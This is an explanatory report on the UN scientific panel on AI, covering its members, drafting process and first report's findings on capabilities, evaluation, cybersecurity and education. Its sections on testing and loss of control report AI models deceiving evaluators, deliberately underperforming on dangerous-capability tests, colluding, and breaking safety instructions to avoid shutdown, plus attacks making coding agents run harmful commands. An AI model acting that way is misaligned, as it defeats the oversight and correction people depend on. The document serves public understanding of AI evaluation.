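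Gill seems to have been right so far. Ressa told the Assembly in June that differences between nations had not been the hardest part and that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on most issues, according to UN Transcripts, though this is a co-chair's own account. Agreement may have been easier because many members, though from different countries, have spent their careers in the same few academic communities.

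### What they know

The Panel is mostly made up of computer scientists. Going by the descriptions on the official list, 32 of the 40 come from computer science, AI or a closely related kind of engineering. The other eight are:

- two physicists, Melahat Bilge Demirköz of Türkiye and Román Orús of Spain
- a philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium
- a journalist, Ressa
- a specialist in children's rights online, Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom
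- a former physician, Bilal Mateen of Pakistan
- a former chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund, Leslie Teo
- a specialist in AI governance, Andrei Neznamov of Russia

These labels are rough. Teo, for instance, now leads the development of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, and could also count as a technologist. Kherroubi Garcia also lists eight people from outside computer science and engineering, but that list includes an environmental scientist and a lawyer and has no economist. In both counts, the panel is weighted heavily toward computer science and engineering.

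The tilt is smaller than it looks, because many of the computer scientists also study how people use AI and how it affects them. Korolova researches the effects of AI on society and holds a joint post in public affairs. Heidari's post is partly in "societal computing". Juho Kim of South Korea studies how people interact with AI, and Balaraman Ravindran founded a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

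But the official list shows few specialists in some of the Panel's subjects. The Panel has a working group on jobs, productivity and development, but Teo is the only economist listed. It has another on human rights, information and democracy, but the list does not describe anyone as a political scientist. Ressa told the Assembly about the Panel's "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists", but the list does not show more than one member in some of those professions, including economics.

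The shortage matters less because the Panel reviews existing research instead of doing its own. A good computer scientist can read a paper on wages, but someone who has worked in labour economics can much more easily judge whether its method is sound or whether most labour economists would accept it. The Panel will probably need to consult outside experts more on economics than on machine learning.

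### Who employs them

Universities are the main employer of about two-thirds of the members. This count, again from the official list, gives each person one main employer:

| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or programme | 3 |
| News organisation or non-profit | 2 |
| Not stated | 2 |

Four of the seven members in the company row work for big American technology firms: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The other three are at Sberbank, a Russian bank; Multiverse Computing, which Orús co-founded in Spain; and Dramé's CoastGIS. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, although both are leading developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

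The two members in the news and non-profit row are Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, and Mateen, the chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH.

The table counts each person under one main employer, which hides a lot of overlap between universities and business. Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, is also a professor at Stanford. Marivate and Piotr Sankowski of Poland count as academics in the table, but each has co-founded a company. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates is a founding partner of a company. Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory.

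Some members also have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The UN's official list includes government and international organisations among the members' backgrounds, but its FAQ mentions only academia, the private sector, civil society and the technical community.

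### The co-chairs

The members elected Bengio and Ressa at their first meeting, held online on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Ressa later described the members as 40 people who did not really know each other. It is therefore not surprising that they chose the two best-known names on the list, a Turing Award winner and a Nobel laureate. The FAQ does not mention whether anyone else stood.

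Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and, according to the official list, the most cited computer scientist in the world. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works to make AI safe. When delegates asked the co-chairs in June which risks they thought most urgent, Bengio said that, in his personal opinion, the world's blind spot was its failure to consider the different directions AI could take, including continued progress at the current rate.

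Ressa campaigns for press freedom and for reliable information online. She told the Assembly that she had once received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and then faced a series of legal cases, and joked that her government was no longer trying to jail her. Speaking for herself, she said that all other fights depend on the fight over facts, because governments cannot solve problems such as climate change without a shared reality.

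Both co-chairs have strong views about AI, but anyone with enough standing to lead the Panel probably would. The resolution gives them little formal power. It makes them the Panel's representatives in its sessions with the Assembly, and according to the FAQ, their job is to "facilitate" the Panel.

The members had to choose one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, taking geographical and gender balance into account. The resolution does not define "developed" or "developing", which could cause arguments over a candidate from Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, for example. Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, clearly met the requirement. The resolution does not set a term for the co-chairs, so they could presumably stay until 2029 unless the members decide otherwise.

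The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs, but they do not seem to have done so, since the list of members at the front of the Preliminary Report marks only the two co-chairs. This is a missed opportunity, because the co-chairs come from the Western and Asia-Pacific groups, and three vice-chairs could have given Africa, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean one each.

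## How does the Panel produce its reports, and when?

The Panel's members write its reports in working groups, with help from UN staff, and no government has to approve the result. They published the Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, 17 weeks after their first meeting. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in "about a month and a half".

### From the first meeting to Madrid

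The members first met online on 3 March. In his opening remarks, which the United Nations published, Guterres gave them "a few months" to establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. Bengio described the methods they came up with when he briefed the Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts. The Panel as a whole chose seven themes, and members ranked the resulting groups and joined the one where they thought their expertise would be most useful. The groups covered:

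- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Preliminary Report has one chapter of findings for each group.

Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the content. The members also agreed unanimously that any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. This was a sensible way to keep the seven groups from writing unconnected papers, but it's unclear how much members used it. Most of them already had two or three Panel meetings a week on top of their jobs.

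The Panel first met in person in Madrid, for three days in April. The meeting opened on 22 April in the lower house of Spain's parliament, according to La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a news release from the Spanish prime minister's office. Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, called for AI "governed by common rules for all" and described the concentration of computing power as "silent colonialism". His speech was rather political for the opening of a panel that cannot recommend policy, though host governments often give such speeches.

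Some members also attended a working dinner at IE University in Madrid, where they answered faculty questions about risk assessment, public trust and the long-term effects of AI. The dinner gave them some contact with outside academics before they finished the report, but it could not replace sending those academics a draft.

At the Madrid meeting, which Bengio called "an unequivocal success", members settled the report's structure and scope and agreed what to do if a member rejected the final text. They also formed an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. This group met weekly, made urgent editorial decisions and checked that no task had been overlooked. Any Panel member could join its meetings.

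### Writing the text

Six weeks of writing after Madrid would have ended in early June, and the other evidence fits that date. Ressa said at the launch that the report's numbers ran through May, and the report cites an Associated Press story dated 1 June. By 19 June Bengio was describing the members' final approval as already given. So the members probably finished the text in the first half of June, which left two or three weeks for editing, layout and translation. The Panel's web page for the report offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

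The members say they held "over 60 virtual meetings" in addition to the three days in Madrid. That is about four a week over the 15 weeks from 3 March to mid-June. If the seven working groups and the full Panel had each met weekly throughout that period, they would have held about 120 meetings. Either the working groups started late or met irregularly, or the figure leaves out some of their meetings.

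The finished document's reference list includes several works twice and one OECD volume three times. These duplicates don't affect the findings, but they tend to appear when several people assemble a text quickly.

### Who decides on the content

The Panel's members produce its reports. They state in the report that the Panel "exercised full discretion" over its contents, and that these do not represent the views of the UN. According to the Panel's FAQ, the Secretariat's role is only to support the members.

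That support was substantial, however. The report names 21 people in the Secretariat:

| Role | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications | 9 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN Industrial Development Organization (1), the Department of Peace Operations (1) |

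UN University is the UN's research and teaching institution. According to a footnote in the report, the three staff from the university answer to the Panel on the content and language of the text, and to the university on administrative matters. They must also keep to the Secretariat's timelines and share what they produce.

This is a reasonable arrangement. A UN manager who disliked a sentence would have no authority to tell the drafters to change it, but the requirement to share material suggests that the Secretariat can see at least some of the text before publication.

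The footnote doesn't cover the nine rapporteurs, and the report doesn't explain what they did. A rapporteur normally takes notes and summarises what a meeting decided. There were enough for each working group to have one, and the Panel may have assigned them that way. If so, their influence on the text was probably modest, though their summaries of long arguments could still have shaped the drafts.

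The United Kingdom's delegate asked in June how the Panel had divided the drafting "between panelists and non-panelists". The co-chairs did not answer directly. Ressa had said earlier in the meeting that support staff had "clear and limited roles", and later described the drafting as collective, with every member free to challenge wording, add evidence or refuse to support a formulation. Outsiders therefore know who has the final say over the text but not how much of it UN staff wrote.

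Even UN websites can be unclear about whether a document comes from the Panel or the UN Secretariat. UNIN, a network of UN staff who work on innovation, describes the November brief as the Panel's work but lists it in its library under "UN Secretariat - ODET".

### What "broad consensus" means

The members write that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous").

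The co-chairs have described the threshold for agreement differently. In June, Bengio told the Assembly that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to what "a sufficient majority" agreed on. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". Her description is hard to reconcile with the members' own disclaimer, so Bengio's is probably closer to what happened. Neither gave a number. In a group of 40, a sufficient majority could mean 21 people or 35, and readers would give a finding much more weight if 35 agreed with it.

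Bengio said that in Madrid the members discussed what to do if one of them disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that they tried to hold up the whole report. They decided that, as the final step, every member would get time to read the complete text and then give it a "go/no-go". Anyone who said no could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not stop publication, though nobody said no.

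Because members decided on the report as a whole, the absence of a printed dissent is weak evidence that they all agreed with any particular sentence. A member who thought the chapter on jobs was too gloomy but liked the rest would more likely have argued for a change, lost, and signed. Rejecting the entire report would have been drastic, especially among colleagues they had been meeting two or three times a week. Ressa told the Assembly that when a member cannot support a formulation, "that dissent stays visible". It may be visible to other members, but the published report does not identify where members disagreed.

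Readers can still see where researchers disagree. The members say, for example, that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge widely because forecasters make different assumptions. The report contains much less about how the 40 members split over such questions.

Ressa argues that the need for agreement made the report cautious, because contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation. She therefore describes what governments received as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is plausible, but the same process should also have removed optimistic claims that some members doubted, so the report may understate members' hopes for AI as well as their concerns. Ressa said the debate had ranged "from risks to opportunities", and that members from developing countries had pushed to include the opportunities.

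### No approval by governments

The Panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval process, in which government delegates must agree to each line of a summary for policymakers.

At the launch, an AFP journalist asked whether a panel that only described the science could achieve much, given the IPCC's experience. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

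I would expect governments to feel less bound by the result, though.

A government that dislikes one of the Panel's findings can point out that it never agreed to it, but it cannot easily disown an IPCC summary it has approved.

The separation between science and policy is also incomplete. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had selected from a large literature "the elements that matter for policy decisions to come". Choosing these elements requires judgment, and two scientists who agree on all the evidence could still choose differently.

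Governments had little time to read the report before discussing it. South Korea's delegate had asked in June to see it ahead of the Global Dialogue. Guterres said at the launch that it was going to every government that morning, and the public could read it at the same time. This treated all states equally but left them five days, including a weekend, before the Geneva meeting. The meeting's programme, in UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*, set aside an hour for the report. The co-chairs were to speak first, followed by short reflections from other members, governments and other participants.

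### Why the first report was "preliminary"

The Global Dialogue set the deadline for the Panel's first report, which was due in Geneva in early July. Bengio told the Assembly that because members were appointed in February, it was clear from the beginning that the report could not be comprehensive by then. The members chose to deliver a preliminary assessment instead. According to the executive summary, they focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

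The members said they would update the report "progressively throughout the year", issue thematic briefs, take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes, and hold "structured consultations" with the scientific community. The commitment to consultations is firmer than the one Bengio gave the Assembly in June.

### The reporting cycle

| Output | How often | In 2026 | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Once a year | Preliminary Report, 1 July | Comprehensive report, 2027 |
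| Presentation at the Global Dialogue | Once a year | Geneva, 6–7 July | New York, May 2027 |
| Thematic briefs | When the Panel thinks necessary | September and November | At the Panel's discretion |
| Update to the General Assembly | Up to twice a year | First update on 19 June | At least one expected each year |

At this rate the Panel could publish six or seven annual reports in the time the IPCC needs for one assessment.

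The Panel says its next annual report will inform the New York session in May 2027, only ten months after the Geneva session. The members will still have far more time than they had in 2026, and they no longer have to create their procedures from scratch. But they also have to write briefs in the meantime, and if they want outside experts to comment on a draft, they will need to finish it early in 2027.

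The FAQ is a little confusing about the date. It says the New York session will take place alongside a UN forum on science and technology, and will also coincide with the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which does not open until September 2027. If the May date holds, the report will come out several months before the review, which would give governments more time to use it.

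The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its September brief, about an incident that summer, as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be out while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Skipping the UN's editing is an easy way to save time. It is unclear whether all 40 members sign off on briefs as they did on the Preliminary Report, because Bengio described that procedure before the Panel had issued any briefs.

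The current members' terms end in February 2029. If the Assembly keeps the present arrangement after its 2027 review, the members should have time to produce one more annual report after the comprehensive one.

### Rules, work plan and outside input

The Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure, a work plan or an open call for outside evidence by December 2026. When the Preliminary Report came out, the main menu of the Panel's website had entries for the report, the members, a timeline, the FAQ and resources, but none for these documents. Most of what the public knows about the Panel's procedures comes from the co-chairs' answers in June and a few paragraphs at the end of the report.

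In June the United Kingdom's delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how it would prioritise research questions over its three-year mandate. The co-chairs answered neither question, though Ressa replied to another the delegate had raised, about the International AI Safety Report.

Publishing the existing procedures would take little work, because the members have already agreed on most of them. A two-page note could explain how a working group agrees on its text, what counts as a sufficient majority and who approves a brief. A call for evidence would take more effort, since someone has to read the submissions, but it is more urgent. For people who want to contribute, the FAQ says that "further information will be shared on the website". The next report is due by May 2027, so researchers with evidence to offer need that information soon.

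## What did the first report say about AI capabilities, control and security?

The Preliminary Report opens with an executive summary and a short chapter on why AI needs an assessment now. It then covers much of its evidence twice, first in eight findings that cut across subjects and then under the seven domains of the Panel's working groups, each with a main takeaway and a list of key points. It ends with the areas where the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions.

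Two of the eight findings are about what AI can do and whether people can control it. The Panel argues that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that AI agents are a "step change" for governance. The other six are mostly about who gains from AI, who controls it and whom it harms.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but they may act too late if they wait for it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma" and cites the International AI Safety Report for the idea.

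As an example, Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and that AI has advanced by the time they appear, according to UN Transcripts. Governments that wait for solid studies will always be judging old technology, but if they act on early signs, they may prepare for a problem that never comes. Bengio advised choosing policies that would work in several futures, including one where progress stalls and one where it continues at its current pace.

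Acting early and waiting can both go wrong, so the dilemma doesn't by itself favour acting early. The Panel leans towards action because it believes some mistakes with AI cannot be reversed. This is reasonable, although bad laws can be hard to reverse too. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", mainly because better measurement would shorten the wait.

### How fast capabilities are improving

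The Panel starts with three benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. The United Nations report gives these top scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
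| FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25% right. In 2023 the best model scored not far above that, and three years later the best model answered nearly every question correctly.

The Panel also notes that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earlier than many experts had predicted. Olympiad problems are new each year, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

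Exam questions are short, though, and have known answers, so scores on them are weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a project that takes days. The Panel assesses this with the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, timed them, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

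The Panel reports that this horizon has been doubling "every four to seven months". The two ends of this range are estimates for different periods. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months as the trend since 2019 and four as a possible faster rate in 2024. A chart in the Preliminary Report similarly shows doubling times of 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024.

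The difference matters a lot because doublings compound. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Starting from there, the two rates give:

| Time after August 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 hours | 18 hours |
| 2 years | 25 hours (three working days) | 146 hours (nearly four working weeks) |
| 3 years | 81 hours (two working weeks) | 1,169 hours (about seven working months) |

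The Panel expects that, if the trend continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Both rates support this, but at the slower one, agents could not complete tasks that take weeks until 2028.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who knew the project would often be faster.

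The Panel doesn't mention the most important caveat, which is the 50% success threshold. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A minister who reads about tasks that AI systems "can accomplish" would probably assume that the systems do so reliably.

### Where these measures stand in December 2026

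The top scores on GPQA Diamond are about 95%, so the test can barely distinguish between the best models any more. The first three tiers of FrontierMath were close to the same point when the Panel wrote its report.

The time horizon has a similar problem. On 8 May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. That day it also added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, presumably the model that had reached the limit. Doubling every four months from GPT-5 would have given a time horizon of only about 11 hours by then. If the new model was really near 16 hours, progress between those two models was faster than either rate in the Preliminary Report.

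The Panel cites the 8 May version of METR's page but omits the warning. The omission matters little for the older measurements on its chart, but it matters a lot for the forecast about tasks lasting days or weeks, which METR could not yet measure well.

METR's later work shows the same difficulty. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. In November METR added much longer tasks and had to estimate how long humans would take to complete them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

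The November update also included work that a computer cannot easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in jobs that depend on judgement. They are not evidence of a general slowdown, because some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

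The Preliminary Report also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from about 40 benchmarks. The Panel reports that the best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index probably shows the direction of progress well, but even a top score does not mean that a model can do a researcher's job to a professional standard.

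### Six problems with testing AI

The Panel gives six reasons why AI is difficult to measure. The first is an imbalance of information. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, they largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

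METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far this imbalance extends. METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. This is a legitimate reason, and METR could at least disclose that there were redactions. Even so, a government reading the assessment has to trust METR's judgement because it cannot check the evidence.

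Test questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The Panel notes that researchers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but it does not estimate how much leaks might have raised the scores it quotes. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and once every leading model scores close to 100%, the results no longer show which is best.

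AI models can deceive people about what they know, plan or can do, and they may recognise when someone is testing them. A model with both abilities could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, because a person told it to or on its own initiative. The developer might then release the model, believing it was harmless.

The sixth problem is testing agents, which carry out long tasks with real tools, so testers need to build a realistic environment instead of writing a set of questions. The Panel thinks evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because the same model can behave differently in another setting. Testing one agent at a time also misses what happens when several interact, for instance if they collude.

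Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable. Evaluators therefore can't correct the results with a single adjustment, such as assuming that every model is somewhat better than its scores.

The Panel describes three kinds of response:

- **Changing tests.** Researchers can replace fixed question lists with new tasks in working computer environments. This helps with leaks and easy tests, but it costs more, and few organisations have invested enough.
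- **Looking inside the model.** Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, provided that this reflects how it really reached the answer. They can also train a detector on the model's internal activity to judge whether it is being honest.
- **Watching models after release.** Developers can share anonymised usage data, and users can report incidents. Nobody has a common standard for the usage data, and developers cannot see how people use models that anyone can download.

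None of the three fixes solves the imbalance of information, and the last two partly depend on solving it. Outsiders can examine a closed model's internal activity only if its developer lets them, and developers also own most of the data on real-world use. At the launch, Ressa listed independent access for measurement first among the things that would improve the evidence. That seems the right priority, because without access outsiders cannot check whether the other fixes work.

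### Why the Panel calls agents a "step change"

The Panel concludes that institutions built around a human decision-maker do not fit AI systems that can do damage "without an identifiable human in the loop". A person usually decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, and can catch a mistake and be held responsible for acting on it. But an AI agent can browse the web, run code, operate a computer and direct other agents, so it may cause harm before anyone has looked at its work.

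In the Panel's view, adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve the outcome, whether that person checks every step or only the final result. The Panel would use people where uncertainty is high, where context or ethics matter, or where no automatic check exists. It also wants regulators to be able to measure human oversight, with clear expectations about when people step in, whether they can undo an agent's actions and who is accountable.

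"Step change" may slightly overstate the legal problem. Banks have used automated trading for decades without a person approving every trade, and are still responsible for the losses. The Panel's case is stronger when agents from different companies work together, because investigators may struggle to establish which one caused the harm.

### AI that helps to build AI

The Panel's evidence that AI is contributing to AI research includes results from two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents beat human experts when the task took up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. On MLE-Bench, which uses problems from data science competitions, results have improved steadily. The Panel considers both sets of results a "floor" for current performance because of their age.

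The report also says that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the number presumably covers only Google. It doesn't show that research is 75% faster, since researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

The Panel is cautious about where this leads and attributes the expectation of faster progress to "some forecasters". At the launch, Bengio described how AI could design a better AI, which could then design an even better one. He said some people in companies thought AI might match the best human researchers within 18 months to two years, but called himself "agnostic".

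By November there was better evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's findings at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

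A smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports this. Researchers gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each person a newer or an older Claude model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with one task. It compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

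Full automation of AI research still looks some way off. In September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not do it, though METR was uncertain. The Panel treated the feedback loop as a forecast in July, but there is now evidence of it at one company, where people are still involved in the process.

### Cybersecurity

The Panel's strongest evidence of a dangerous capability comes from cybersecurity. Within weeks of testing in spring 2026, preview models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in a widely used video tool for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the relevant code five million times.

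Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but the increase is at least 1,300% by its own figures. The jump may be partly due to a concentrated effort by Mozilla, as well as to better AI models.

On CyberGym, a test in which agents try to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Much of the Panel's information on cyber capabilities comes from Anthropic, which developed the Mythos models. But outsiders can check these claims more easily than most, because they can test whether a reported flaw exists.

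The same skill helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic initially limited its model to selected organisations, which gave only those defenders a head start. The Panel observes that a private developer was making a decision that affected international security, and that most countries had no part in it.

AI agents can also be attacked. The Panel cites an academic study in which attacks got widely used coding agents to run harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. That is the highest rate the study found, and it doesn't show how often real criminals succeed.

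### Loss of control

The Panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel expects the risk of losing control to grow as people give agents more freedom. It also thinks a model that hid its goals or abilities would be hard to catch with current oversight.

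The report is not always consistent about where its evidence comes from. The executive summary places the shutdown behaviour "in laboratory settings", but the chapter on findings describes deception as "increasingly observed in practice" and gives much the same behaviour as its example. Laboratory results can show that a model acts this way under certain conditions, but not how often models do so in ordinary use, which the Panel does not estimate.

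Sorting the main findings by type of evidence makes the differences clearer:

| Subject | Observed in the real world | Seen in tests | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Developers use AI to write much of their code | Agents beat experts on tasks of up to two hours | A feedback loop that speeds up AI progress |
| Cybersecurity | AI found old flaws in major software, and criminals used AI to assist attacks | 83.1% on CyberGym, and up to 84% success against coding agents | Automated attacks that outpace human teams |
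| Control | The Panel refers to violated instructions but gives no clear example from ordinary use | Models broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and some recognised tests | People lose control of highly autonomous systems |

The evidence on control is the weakest of the three, although the possible harm is the greatest. This is another example of the evidence dilemma, because the most convincing proof that people can lose control of an AI system would be an actual loss of control. The Panel returned to the subject in September, after an incident that summer involving the AI company Hugging Face.

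Some of the projections also needed more hedging. In its chapter on AI science, the Panel lists "self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration as long-term developments, without giving dates or probabilities. It mentions shortages of energy and good data but does not describe a future in which progress stops. Bengio told journalists that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about AI's future, but his own answers conveyed that uncertainty better than the chapter does.

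### Bengio's warning and the report's wording

In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. The Preliminary Report makes related points but does not combine them in this way. It says there is no guarantee that agents will obey instructions, and separately warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". After this warning, the Panel gives the example of inexperienced people using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology, then discusses the lack of reliable ways to control autonomous systems.

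Bengio's version is more alarming, since an agent can disobey an instruction without causing a catastrophe. It is compatible with the report, though, and at the launch briefing the same day he used almost exactly the report's wording. Neither version gives a probability or defines "catastrophic". Saying that there is no guarantee is also a fairly weak claim, because scientists can rarely guarantee that a powerful technology will never cause a disaster.

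The UN's publicity went further than the report in two other places. The Panel's web page gives the report's central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. The report says that AI development is already outpacing efforts to manage it, but not that those efforts cannot catch up. In the press release, Ressa described the risks "to our species" as too high, but the report does not assess any threat to humanity's survival.

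## What did the first report say about benefits, jobs, inequality and rights?

The Panel found that AI already brings benefits in science, health, education and farming, but that access to AI doesn't guarantee them. People also need skills, good data, working institutions and tools that suit local conditions. The Panel considers the evidence strongest for task-specific AI, built for one job such as reading eye scans. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, can do many jobs, and the Panel thinks they are harder to govern in areas such as medicine.

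The Panel compares AI to electricity, which reached factories decades before it clearly made them more productive, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Similarly, a hospital could buy an AI system and gain little from it until staff changed how they worked.

### A tutoring trial in Türkiye

The Panel's most detailed example from education is a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had extra instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers.

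According to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), the trial took place in about 50 classrooms at one large school in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, a teacher gave a lesson, students practised with whatever help their group had, and then everyone took an exam without help.

| Group | Help during practice | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
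|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Textbook and notes | – | – |
| GPT Base | Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The Panel reports the practice gains correctly and mentions that the GPT Base group did worse afterwards. But it leaves out that the GPT Tutor group did no better on the exam than students with a textbook, which is the most important result for anyone thinking of buying an AI tutor. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, states that result plainly. The Panel writes only that the safeguards "reduced the negative effects", under a heading about AI tutoring "for durable learning". The trial shows that good design can prevent harm, but not that AI tutoring improves learning.

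The Panel also suggests that the GPT Base group had weaker "long-term skill acquisition". The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial can't show what students remembered months later.

Students using GPT Tutor probably scored higher in practice partly because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and many students copied its mistakes. Today's models make far fewer errors in school maths, which should raise practice scores but would not stop students from copying.

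The example also complicates the Panel's distinction between task-specific and general-purpose AI, because both tutors ran on the same general-purpose model. A set of instructions and some worked solutions distinguished one tutor from the other.

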